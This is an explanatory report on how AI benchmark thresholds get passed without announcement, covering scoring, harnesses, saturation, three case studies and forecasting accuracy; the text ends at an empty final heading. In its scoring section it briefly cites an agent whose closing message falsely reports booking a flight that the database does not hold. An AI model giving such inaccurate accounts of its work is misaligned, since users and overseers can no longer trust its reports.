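# How hard AI capability tests are passed without announcement, and how evaluators track saturated benchmarks

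## What a capability test measures and what saturation means

AI developers and outside evaluators use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, to measure what a model can do and compare it with other models. Researchers often name a threshold on a benchmark in advance, such as the score of a team of human experts, and try to predict when a model will reach it. These predictions can be wrong by years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* surveyed 46 biology and biosecurity experts and 22 generalist forecasters. Most participants expected AI to match a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test only after 2030. OpenAI's o3, a general-purpose model already on sale, had done so by April 2025.

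How a model can pass such a mark unannounced depends on what goes into a score and what developers publish when they change a model.

### What goes into a score

An item is one question or task in a benchmark. A question can be scored with an answer key. For a job given to an agent (a model that acts through software tools over many steps), evaluators usually write programs that inspect the result. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) built 507 agent items from office work such as refunds, changed bookings and insurance claims. The agent talks to a simulated customer, who gives some facts only when asked. It must also follow a company policy that can run to several thousand words. Programs then compare the company's database with the state the task required, and one wrong or extra change fails the item. They check the database because the agent's closing message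 can be wrong. In an example from Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an agent can report that it booked a flight when the database holds no reservation.

Initial scores on a benchmark depend largely on which questions it includes. Nearly 1,000 experts contributed to Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of graduate-level questions, and the organisers rejected every question that a leading model of the time could answer, according to the University of Sydney's *AI is failing Humanity's Last Exam* (2026). This filter partly explains why OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 2.7% when the exam came out in early 2025.

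The ceiling is the highest score that a model can reach. It is nominally 100% but often lower in practice, because answer keys contain errors and some tasks are impossible as written. Anthropic describes items in Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, that told the agent to write a script without saying where to save it, although the tests looked in one particular place. The company's rule of thumb is that an item is probably broken if a strong model fails it in all of a hundred attempts. Scoring rules can also reject a good answer. Claude Opus 4.5, one of Anthropic's models, failed a flight-booking item because it had found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected solution. Since nobody knows the true ceiling of most benchmarks, *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) uses the best score that any model has achieved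 as a stand-in.

The human baseline is the score of a defined group of people on the same test under stated conditions. A claim that a model "matches experts" means little unless the reader knows which experts. In the virology forecast, the baseline was the score of the best of five teams, which is much harder to match than the average score of individual virologists. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, asks developers to state how many people took part, their qualifications, how the developer recruited them, what resources they could use, and how their test differed from the model's.

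### The harness, the elicitation and the number of attempts

A model working on a long task runs inside a harness, the software that passes it inputs, keeps notes and carries out its actions. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) collects cases in which the same model was tested in different harnesses. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming tasks, in a standard harness used for every model, and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding product. The six leading models in the standard harness scored within 4.9 points of one another, about half the 9.5 points that changing the harness added to Claude Opus 4.5's score.

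Zhang and colleagues gathered striking cases to support a position, so the typical effect is probably smaller. It also varies by benchmark. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) estimates how similarly different harnesses rank the same models, on a scale from 0 to 1. The estimate is 0.85 for CORE-Bench Hard and 0.15 for OnlineMind2Web, though the second figure is very uncertain, with a plausible range of almost 0 to 0.58. So the choice of harness barely changes the ranking on some benchmarks but may determine which model comes first on others.

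The harness is one part of elicitation, which covers all the prompts, tools, effort and attempts that a tester uses to bring out what a model can do. *Frontier Lag* (2026) treats a capability claim that leaves out the elicitation as only a claim about a testing configuration. A genuine success under some configuration shows that the model can do the task, but a failure shows only that it did not do the task with those prompts and tools, and a better setup may lead to success.

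A model's score depends on how many attempts it gets, because models give different answers on different runs. The usual score, pass@1, is the share of items that a model solves in a single attempt. Pass@k is the share that it solves at least once in k attempts. If a model has a 30% chance of solving an item each time, its chance of solving it at least once in five independent attempts is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%.

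Evaluators have to estimate pass@k from a limited number of runs, and putting the observed success rate into the formula gives an estimate that is too low on average. Suppose a model solved an item in 2 of 20 runs. Using 10% as the success rate gives a pass@5 of 41%. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) instead calculates the share of all possible groups of five runs that contain at least one success. Of the 15,504 possible groups, 8,568 contain no successes, so the estimate is 45%. The difference is small here, but it could put two laboratories that use different methods on opposite sides of a threshold.

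### Passing, saturating and mastering

People often confuse three different events. A model passes a benchmark when it reaches a threshold set in advance. A benchmark saturates when the top models score near its ceiling and their scores no longer distinguish them. A model masters a task when it can do that kind of work reliably, including on cases outside the benchmark.

Suppose a benchmark has 400 questions and human experts average 55% on it. Chance alone moves scores a little. The standard error of a score p on n questions is √(p(1 − p)/n), and the standard error of the difference between two models' scores is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. If model A scores 78% and model B scores 70%, the standard error of the difference is about 3.1 points. A gap of more than about 6 points (1.96 standard errors) is unlikely to be luck, and the gap here is 8 points. Here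 are three possible situations with three models each.

| Scores of the three models | Gap needed to tell two models apart | State of the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| 78%, 70%, 62% | 6 to 7 points | All three have passed the human baseline, and the benchmark still separates them |
| 95%, 94.5%, 94% | about 3 points | Saturated |
| 41%, 40%, 39% | about 7 points | Stagnated, with no model at the human baseline |

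(The calculation treats the models' errors as independent. Comparing them question by question usually gives a sharper test.)

In the top row, every model is better than the experts, but the benchmark still distinguishes between the models. Akhtar and colleagues leave human scores out of their definition of saturation for this reason, and also because good human baselines are scarce. Their definition requires the top models to be statistically alike and close to the ceiling. They measure the first condition with an index from 0 to 1. When only the first condition holds, the benchmark has stagnated. The distinction matters because stagnation can end. Some older benchmarks on which the top models had similar scores began to separate them again after developers introduced models that reason at length or use tools.

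A benchmark can also saturate without any model passing it. If the threshold were 97% and the answer key were wrong on 5% of questions, scores achieved without cheating would level off around 95%.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gives real examples of both kinds in *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026). GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, distinguished between models for an unusually long time but has now saturated. On an optimisation task, such as making a program run as fast as possible, models can keep improving after they beat the human record, if there is one. Epoch AI sees no reason to treat such a benchmark as no longer useful when models reach the human level.

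Mastery is harder to establish than either of the others. Li and colleagues ran every model twenty times on each of their 507 office tasks. Claude Opus 5 solved 66.5% of tasks on a single attempt and 47.5% on all twenty. If it had the same 66.5% chance on every task, it would have solved only about 3 tasks in 10,000 on all twenty attempts. Its ability is therefore very uneven, since it gets nearly half the tasks right practically every time and is unreliable or fails on the rest. Qwen3.8-27B, a much smaller model whose parameters anyone can download, solved 51.7% of tasks on a single attempt, 89.4% at least once in twenty (pass@20), and only 10.9% every time. Qwen would pass a threshold of 85% on pass@20, although a business that gave it these tasks would see it fail about half the time.

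A model may therefore pass a test while falling well short of mastery, and how far saturation falls short of mastery is an open question. Akhtar and colleagues accept that when a benchmark is well made and measures the skill in its title, scores bunched at the ceiling can mean that models have learned the skill. Scores can also bunch there because the test is too small or too narrow to detect the remaining differences.

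### What counts as a routine update

A model that nobody presented as a breakthrough can pass thresholds of this kind. Developers change the models they sell every few weeks, and the documentation they publish depends heavily on the type of change.

- The most visible kind is a new version in an existing model line. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November 2026, less than eleven weeks after GPT-6 Astra. With a new version a developer usually publishes an announcement and a system card, the document in which it reports test results and its safety assessment. These contain benchmark scores, but the developer picks the benchmarks. Akhtar and colleagues went through 61 reports that major developers released between 2022 and 2025 and found 190 different benchmarks in them.
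- A developer can also put a new snapshot, meaning a new fixed copy of a model, behind a name that stays the same. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) records this for the model name "chat-latest" on 6 August, 7 October and 24 November. Each time there is a note of a few sentences, with no scores, which adds that such updates will continue regularly. Google has similar names ending in "latest" and promises an email two weeks before it changes the model behind one.
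- Trial models reach users before a general release. Google releases "experimental" models to gather feedback and may withdraw them. Its "preview" models are closer to finished products, and customers can already build on them. Google's public list gives a preview model a line or so of description and no test results. Fuller documentation may come separately, or later.
- A change of default settings leaves the model alone and alters what surrounds it. On 30 October 2026 OpenAI changed how its Agents API, a service for building agents, handles compaction, which condenses the earlier part of a long session to make room for more. Compaction now runs in the background unless the customer switches that off. OpenAI's note warns that this may increase usage, and does not discuss whether agents do better or worse at their tasks.

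Repairing a model can also make its test scores out of date. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September 2026, and three days later fixed a fault that had weakened their understanding of images. It advised customers who use images to rerun their evaluations. Scores on visual tasks from those three days are probably too low for the repaired models.

### What "quiet" can mean

An unannounced pass occurs when a model passes a threshold and the developer does not report it when the model becomes available. The developer may never have run the test, or may have kept the result to itself. If the developer printed the result in a table that nobody remarked on, the pass does not count as unannounced, because the information was public.

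A result in Epoch AI's essay comes close to this last case. Anthropic's Claude Mythos scored 80% on GraphWalks, which tests whether a model can keep track of a great deal of information at once. Earlier scores had been below 40%. The essay mentions the jump in one sentence and cites a table in the system card in a footnote. Nobody seems to have set a threshold on GraphWalks beforehand, so this was not strictly a pass, but the model would have passed a threshold of 50% or 70% with just as little notice.

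When a model has no published score, outsiders cannot tell whether it was never tested or the result was not reported. OpenAI's notes on "chat-latest", for example, contain no scores. Public leaderboards do not help much. Akhtar and colleagues found that many are not updated regularly and may omit new models, and they warn that developers may report results selectively. A missing score is therefore weak evidence about ability.

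Models can be tested more or less thoroughly. A developer may run a benchmark once, in a plain harness, and record a score just under the threshold, while an outsider with better tools gets the same model over it. The 9.5-point gap between two harnesses on SWE-bench Pro would be large enough to account for such a difference. The developer's report would then be accurate but would omit the pass.

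## Three cases in which outsiders found the pass first

Three of the better-documented cases come from virology, the transcription of old handwriting, and chess. They fit the definition of an unannounced pass to different degrees. Virology is the only one in which forecasters had predicted a date for reaching the threshold before anyone published the result.

### Virology

The Forecasting Research Institute ran its survey between December 2024 and February 2025, according to TIME. Besides giving dates, the 46 experts and 22 forecasters estimated the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths, and how that risk would change under thirteen scenarios for what AI could do. The median expert put the risk at 0.3%, and at 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. So the respondents thought this threshold was dangerous, and most of them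 expected AI to reach it only after 2030. Of the experts, 78% held a doctorate and 59% reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology.

The test was the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), created by researchers from the pandemic-prevention nonprofit SecureBio, the Center for AI Safety, the MIT Media Lab and the Brazilian university UFABC, according to Chow's *AI Outsmarts Virus Experts in the Lab, Raising Biohazard Fears*. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* reports that 68 experts submitted more than 500 problems from their own laboratory work. Reviewers edited the problems and tried them on non-experts, and 322 questions remained, 221 of them with an image. The designers wanted questions that a web search would not easily answer, and they left out openly hazardous material.

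SecureBio then gave virologists questions from the fields they said they knew best. With internet access, they averaged 22.1%, according to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and outscored 94% of the experts on the questions each expert answered. The test was still far from saturated at that score.

The institute had asked its forecasters about a team, so these individual scores are not enough to answer its question. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* explains that the researchers measured a team baseline because the median expert in the survey had linked this threshold to a fivefold rise in risk, which made it worth finding out how close AI was to it. SecureBio helped measure five teams, and the best team's score became the bar. o3 matched this bar even though a team can give each question to whichever member knows the method,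 and the best of five scores is above the average even when the teams are equally good, by about 1.2 standard deviations if scores are normally distributed. The institute ran the team study after the survey, so the forecasters were probably predicting when AI would reach a bar that nobody had yet put a number on.

How long the pass went unrecorded depends on the threshold. If the threshold is the best team's score, the delay was short, because o3 was new in April 2025 and the institute's comparison uses scores from that month. The delay was much longer if the threshold is the typical expert's score. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025) reports that among older models in the same comparison, GPT-4o outscored 53% of the experts, Gemini 1.5 Pro outscored 67%, and o1 reached the 89th percentile. SecureBio says AI systems began to exceed human virologists in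 February 2024, fourteen months before it published the test.

No developer could have reported a VCT score in February 2024. In *When AI outgrows our best scientists*, a post he shared with Seth Donoughe, SecureBio's Ben Mueller recalls first meeting Donoughe that month. Donoughe went on to lead the work on the test. By the time of the survey, he was already running AI systems on it, but the respondents did not know this. Some of the models then on sale had surpassed the typical expert, though perhaps not the best team.

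Justen (2025) has since checked the scores in *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, running 27 models released between November 2022 and April 2025 through eight biology benchmarks, ten times each. On the VCT's text-only questions, the top score rose more than fourfold, and o3 did twice as well as the expert virologists. The repeated runs make luck an unlikely explanation. The check is only partly independent, since the MIT Media Lab, which lists the study on its site, also helped build the VCT.

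The human scores are harder to verify. Specialists averaged 22.1% on their own subjects, which may mean that the questions are very hard or that the specialists disagree about the right answers. Donoughe wrote in 2026 that scientists tend to overestimate both their own abilities and how far they agree on points they regard as uncontroversial. If the answer key sometimes follows one school of laboratory practice, a competent virologist from another school loses marks. This probably would not erase a twofold lead, but it makes "better than 94% of experts" a weaker claim than it sounds.

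High scores on troubleshooting questions also did not lead to measurable help for beginners in a trial from the summer of 2025. Parry, Williams and colleagues describe the trial in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The nonprofit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks. One group had only the internet, and the other also had several current language models, some without their biosecurity safeguards. In the internet-only group, 6.6% finished all three core tasks, compared with 5.2% in the group with models. That is about five people against four, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect in either direction. It does rule out the very large benefit that a reader of the VCT scores might have assumed.

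### Handwriting

Mark Humphries, a historian who writes the newsletter Generative History, uses old handwriting as a private benchmark. He and Lianne Leddy put together 50 English-language documents from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, about 10,000 words in dozens of hands. The writing ranges from barely literate scrawl to a formal secretary's hand. They chose documents they believed were absent from the models' training data, though they could not be certain.

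They measure the share of characters and the share of words that a model gets wrong. Under the strict count, a wrong comma or capital is an error and makes the whole word wrong. The lenient count ignores punctuation and capitalisation mistakes, which rarely change the meaning.

In Generative History's *Has Google Quietly Solved Two of AI’s Oldest Problems?*, from October 2025, Humphries wrote that a few months earlier he had thought expert-level models were still years away. Language models favour likely sequences of words, but old letters are full of details that context does not predict, such as whether a surname is Darby or Derby, or whether a bill is for 331 or 339 dollars. He had thought models might level off a little below human experts.

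His own figures suggested otherwise. Each generation of Google's Gemini models had made 50% to 70% fewer errors than the one before. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 11% of words and 4% of characters wrong on the strict count, so a similar reduction would bring the error rates down to 3.3% to 5.5% of words and 1.2% to 2% of characters. The next model's error rates fell within both ranges.

Google had not yet released that model when Humphries used it. AI Studio, Google's website for trying out models, sometimes showed users two answers and asked which was better. Developers often test new models this way shortly before release, and users on X had been sharing rumours for a week. Humphries uploaded a document and resubmitted it, sometimes thirty times or more, until a second answer appeared. Because he kept hitting usage limits, he tested only five documents, a little over 1,000 words in total. He had tried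 to pick the most difficult ones.

| Model and test | Characters wrong, strict | Words wrong, strict | Characters wrong, lenient | Words wrong, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 50 documents | 4% | 11% | 2% | 4% |
| Unnamed model, 5 documents | 1.7% | 6.5% | 0.56% | 1.22% |
| Gemini 3 Pro preview, 50 documents, ten runs | 1.67% | 4.42% | 0.69% | 1.33% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, same test | 4.28% | 9.03% | 2.53% | 4.38% |

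On the lenient count, the unnamed model got about a dozen words wrong. If errors were independent, a dozen in 1,000 words would be consistent with a true error rate from about 0.5% to 2%. Errors cluster in difficult documents, so the real uncertainty is wider. Humphries described his trial as a first impression and promised a proper test.

He could keep the promise because Google DeepMind gave him access a few days before the launch in November. The access also let him confirm, in Generative History's *The Sugar Loaf Test*, that he had been using an early version of Gemini 3. He and Leddy then ran all 50 documents through the preview model ten times. The results are in the table's third row and come from Generative History's *Gemini 3 Solves Handwriting Recognition and it’s a Bitter Lesson*. The testers had set the model's randomness to zero, and it transcribed each page almost identically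 every time, so the 100,000 words are close to the same 10,000 counted ten times.

Gemini 3 did best when it reasoned as little as possible before answering. Its scores at that setting were up to 75% better than when the testers let it reason for longer. Humphries also warned that the model in Google's consumer app was very different from the one he had reached through the developer interface. A historian who tried the app, or who turned up the reasoning in the hope of better results, might well have concluded that little had changed.

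The evidence that the model reached the level of a human expert is weaker than the evidence that it improved. The two historians did not have professionals transcribe the same 50 documents. Humphries relied instead on a 1980s study of typists copying typewritten text, in which experienced typists got 0.95% of characters wrong and novices 3.2%. On the strict count, Gemini 3 falls between the two groups, and Humphries compares it to an early-career typist. It beats the experienced typists only on the lenient count. He argues that people would do worse on handwriting than on typescript, which is very plausible, but he did not measure it.

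An account book entry shows another weakness of relying on one tester. In October Humphries uploaded a page that an Albany merchant's clerk had written in 1758. An entry for a loaf of sugar contained the figure "145", a price of 1 shilling and 4 pence, and a total of 19 shillings and 1 penny. The unnamed model transcribed the figure as 14 lb 5 oz. At 16 pence per pound, the total of 229 pence buys 14.3125 pounds, which is exactly 14 pounds and 5 ounces. The model had broken the instruction to copy the text as written, but the weight was right, and Humphries took this as a sign of spontaneous reasoning.

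He tried hundreds of times to repeat the result but never saw the unnamed model in AI Studio again. One of his readers offered a more ordinary explanation. The gap between the 4 and the 5 seemed slightly wider, so a model with sharper vision could have read "14 5". In November Humphries himself wrote the figure as "14 5" and called the space ambiguous. The newer version usually copied the number without units, but when he changed the prompt to ask for an interpretation, it gave the correct weight in all 20 attempts. The later tests therefore support the claim that the newer version has the skill, while the October result remains a single observation that other people could not examine.

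Humphries published his finding about a month before the public could use Gemini 3. Google's launch figures covered well-known benchmarks such as GPQA, and the company had no particular reason to report on a historian's private test. He acknowledges the test's limits, since it uses a small set of English documents like those he works with. A reader who used Gemini for similar work reported that it sometimes skipped whole lines or substituted words, errors that were not in the list from the 50 documents.

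### Chess

The chess case is much older, and no forecast preceded it. In 2023 people shared videos of ChatGPT confidently making illegal moves. Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist and casual player, found that GPT-4 could not finish a game against him without making a few illegal moves. Until then, developers had built the neural networks that played chess well specifically for chess, giving them the rules and having them practise against themselves.

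On Monday 18 September 2023, OpenAI released gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a completion model, which continues a piece of text rather than replying to messages as a chat model does. OpenAI described its abilities as similar to those of GPT-3 era models, which gave no reason to expect a new skill. Within days, users noticed that it could play chess. By that Friday, Carlini had connected the model to Lichess, a chess website, so that anyone with an account could challenge it (*Playing chess with large language models*, 2023).

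The software gave the model the game so far in standard notation, under a heading that presented the players as two famous grandmasters, and took the model's continuation as its next move. The model had to work out where the pieces stood from the list of moves alone.

Players estimated the model's strength at roughly 1800 on the Elo scale, the standard rating system for chess, and some put it nearer 2000. A rating of 1800 is the level of a strong club player, and a 2000-rated player should take about 76% of the available points against an opponent at that level. The match evidence is informal. One player, who estimated his own rating in the 1900s, lost more fast games against the model than he won. He then steered a game into a closed position after an unusual opening, and in that game the model looked no better than the chat models.

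Carlini tested it more systematically. The model made no illegal moves in a few thousand. The closest it came was a misunderstanding about notation, when a player castled kingside and the model added two characters that changed the move to queenside castling. He also tested it on several thousand puzzles from real Lichess games, requiring it to find every move of the solution. He included the full record of the game up to each position, because the model played well only with that history. It solved one puzzle rated 2600, which involved an apparent queen sacrifice, but failed some that a beginner would find trivial.

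In his most informative experiment, Carlini used a program to find, for each puzzle, a different sequence of legal but absurd moves that reached the same position. A conventional chess program would choose the same move either way, but the language model solved only about half as many puzzles with the absurd history. Carlini thought the absurd moves may have led the model to predict more weak moves, as in a game between weak players, or may have disrupted its internal representation of the board. In both cases, it was predicting how a game record would continue, which usually resembles trying to win because most published games are good ones.

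Nobody knew at first why an unremarkable completion model could do this when GPT-4 could not. Users had a clue, because ChatGPT played better when given a specialised prompt that included the full record of the game. It then played legally for 20 or 30 moves at about 1000 Elo, whereas in ordinary conversation it sometimes broke the rules by the eighth move.

The blogger Dynomight gave a fuller account in November 2024 after comparing a range of models. *OK, I can partly explain the LLM chess weirdness now* (Willison, 2024), a summary of the findings by the software developer Simon Willison, attributes much of the difference to the format, because recasting a game as a conversation makes the model's moves far worse. Dynomight got GPT-4o, a chat model, to play almost as well as gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct by showing it three examples of a position with a legal reply and having it write out all the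 previous moves before choosing the next one.

This is evidence against the idea that training a model for conversation destroys the skill, because three examples would probably not have restored it if GPT-4o had lost it completely. It seems more likely that the chat format hid most of the skill and a better prompt recovered it, although "almost as well" is consistent with some of it having been lost.

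The other part of the explanation is the training data. OpenAI disclosed in a December 2023 paper that it had trained GPT-4 on chess games in standard notation, including only games between players rated 1800 or higher. Willison thinks this explains why, as of late 2024, no other company's model had shown any talent for chess. The connection between the 1800 cut-off and the 1800 playing strength is weak, because the disclosure concerns GPT-4, a different model, and the average player in the data was rated above 1800.

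OpenAI's customers recorded the skill in gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct within four days. With GPT-4o it took about six months, because nobody had published a prompt that brought the skill out. Neither result was strictly a pass, since no one had set a threshold in advance.

### What was quiet in each case

None of the cases involves a developer that ran a test, saw a pass and hid it. In virology, the models were already on sale, but no one could find the pass until SecureBio wrote a test. Humphries already had a test but could reach the model only by chance. Anyone could have tested the completion model's chess at any time, but OpenAI's description of the model gave users no reason to. OpenAI had chosen the training games itself, but there is no sign that it knew how well the model played.

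The time between a model's release and the discovery of its pass also varied. It was over a year for the typical virologist's score and a few days for the chess model. For handwriting, an outsider published the result before the model's release. Unlike these three passes, the jump on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of interactive puzzles, came with an announcement.

A possible case from 2026 also involves the VCT. SecureBio had access to two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026, before the release. The later version scored 52.0%, better than every expert who had taken the test. Beating every expert is a natural threshold to care about, but SecureBio mentions only in a parenthesis that one other model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, had already done it. This is fairly weak evidence of an unannounced pass, because Google may have reported the result elsewhere and OpenAI had given SecureBio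 access for testing, so neither company was necessarily surprised.

Refusals could also hide a pass. In the same assessment, SecureBio ran a related test on human pathogens. Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the questions and GPT-5.4 refused 35%, yet both scored higher than GPT-5.5 on the questions they answered. Counting refusals as wrong answers makes such a model look less knowledgeable than it is. Excluding refusals could overstate Claude Opus 4's knowledge, because the few questions it answered may well be easier than the rest.

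By late 2026, beating the experts on this kind of test had become ordinary. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November, reports scores between 48.3% and 61% on the pathogen test for every model it compares. The reference score is 31%, which is already above the median expert's. The developer published those numbers, so this was not an unannounced pass.

Well-documented cases are few, and these three are probably not typical. People retell them because the results were surprising and because somebody with the right test or the right hobby wrote them up in detail. A pass on a skill that no such person tests could go unrecorded for much longer. False reports of a pass also tend to go unrecorded, because few people write up a rumour that turns out to be wrong. In the week when Humphries tried the unnamed model, for example, users were claiming that it could produce working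 copies of whole operating systems from a single prompt.

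## How well experts forecast when a test will be passed

Forecasts that turn out too late, such as the virology one, attract more attention than forecasts that come true. To measure how accurate forecasters usually are, researchers have to record predictions in advance and score all of them. Several groups have done this since 2021.

### Forecasts made years ahead

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some were experts on subjects such as AI, pandemics or climate change, and others were superforecasters, people whose predictions in earlier tournaments had been unusually accurate. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that were resolved first. Four of them concerned tests of AI: MATH (school competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions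 on many academic subjects), QuALITY (questions about long passages of text) and the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

| Test | Probability experts gave to the actual result | Probability superforecasters gave to it |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% |

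Events that a good forecaster gives a 25% chance should happen a quarter of the time, so one such result is only weak evidence of poor forecasting. Four out of four looks much worse. Multiplying the probabilities gives about 1 in 500 for the experts and about 1 in 30,000 for the superforecasters, but this assumes the outcomes were independent. General progress in language models probably drove all four results, so anyone who underestimated that progress would have given forecasts that were too low on every question, which is closer to one big mistake than to four.

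The same forecasters were too optimistic about green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. So the low AI forecasts don't seem to come from general caution about technology.

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor, had found a similar error in forecasting contests that he ran from 2021. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), the MATH results were in the far upper tail of what AI experts and superforecasters had predicted. Steinhardt and the crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting website, made the most accurate forecasts. Machine-learning researchers improved in the second year, but superforecasters kept guessing too low. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports instead that experts underpredicted progress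 by more than the forecasters did. Because the two reports disagree, these contests are poor evidence about which group to trust. In the 2022 tournament, the experts did better on the AI tests, but the two groups were about equally accurate overall.

### Forecasts made a year ahead

Forecasters did much better over a single year. Around the start of 2025, the AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, surveyed 421 people about where five benchmarks would stand at the end of the year. Epoch AI later compared their answers with the results.

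| Benchmark | Best score at the time | Median forecast | Result | Share of forecasters' 80% ranges that contained the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; 1 is the human expert level) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55.0% | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
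| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2.0% | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |

Two median forecasts were almost exact, one was 7 points too high, and two were too low, by 13 and 20 points. Epoch AI called the OSWorld forecast fairly close when it believed the result was 66.3%, but it later corrected the result to 72.6%, which doubled the forecast's error. Forecasters could also give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result, and on average about 81% of these ranges did (last column). Fewer than half of the respondents gave a range, and they may have been the more careful ones.

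The forecasters were unusual in that most had some background in AI, usually five years or less, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Their optimism about AI may therefore explain some of their accuracy, although those who expected such machines by 2030 forecast the benchmarks no better than those who expected them later. Forecasts about biology were again less accurate. The median respondent gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from medium to high during 2025, and it did.

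Forecasts from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel have proved inaccurate. The panel is the Forecasting Research Institute's recurring survey of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In its fourth wave, in late 2025, the median expert expected the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had already reached 33% by the time the institute published *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

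The apparent five-year miss is based on a set of only 15 problems, as a reader's comment under the article points out. GPT-5.2 solved five of them, while earlier models had solved at most one each and three in total. With so few problems, a score of 33% is statistically compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 15% to 58%, so the new model had clearly improved but its lead over the forecast is uncertain.

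The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the results of the eighth survey wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. One question was about the 80% time horizon measured by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR rates software tasks by how long they take a human expert, and the 80% horizon is the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. It stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened. For the end of 2026, the median expert forecast 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR put the 80% horizon of a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

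In 2026, too, a forecaster with a good record seems to have underestimated AI progress. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third among the 421 respondents to the 2025 survey, published her forecasts for 2026 on 14 January. Within weeks she wrote in Planned Obsolescence (2026) that her software engineering forecasts already seemed "much too conservative".

### Two tests in research mathematics

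When Epoch AI released FrontierMath in November 2024, the best model solved about 2% of the problems. The mathematician Terence Tao said the hardest ones would "resist AIs for several years at least". A month later, OpenAI reported 25% for o3. The Obsolete Newsletter collected reactions from Epoch AI's director, Jaime Sevilla, who said the result was far better than his team had expected so soon, and from Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research and had expected it to take more than a year.

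OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026), reports 97.6% on Tier 4, the research-level part of FrontierMath. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) lists 43 problems, two of them public, so the score matches solving 40 of the 41 private ones. Tier 4 was an expansion of the original benchmark, so Tao was probably not talking about these problems. But Epoch AI describes them as exceptionally difficult, and a model solved nearly all of them less than two years after he spoke. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to part of it, which is a reason for some suspicion, but this can't explain most of the result because Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scores 87.8% in the same table.

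Other forecasts of FrontierMath scores were too high. The Metaculus question *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2026?* drew 293 forecasters and resolved No. The Epoch AI staff member who reviewed the 2025 survey had written in May 2025 that the score should clearly exceed 50% by December, and had thought even 75% a reasonable forecast.

A newer test surprised the 49 mathematicians who wrote it. In spring 2026, they compiled 100 questions with known answers that were unique and hard to guess, mostly at a workshop described in *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (Stump, Calvo Cortes and colleagues, 2026). The organisers accepted a question only if at most three of five leading models answered it correctly. Christian Stump, who led the project, has said he expected 20 to 40 of the questions to be too hard for every public model.

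After single attempts by the models, 41 questions remained unsolved. The data company Surge AI then ran three of the five models twenty times on each question, which reduced the number to 16. Heavier-reasoning versions of two of those models, with three attempts each, reduced it to two by 2 June. Newer models tried all the questions again in September, leaving only one that no model had ever solved. Stump gave his expectation after seeing the results, so it is a recollection and not a recorded forecast. Still, it would have been about right if the evaluation had stopped at the single attempts.

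### Why the forecasts missed

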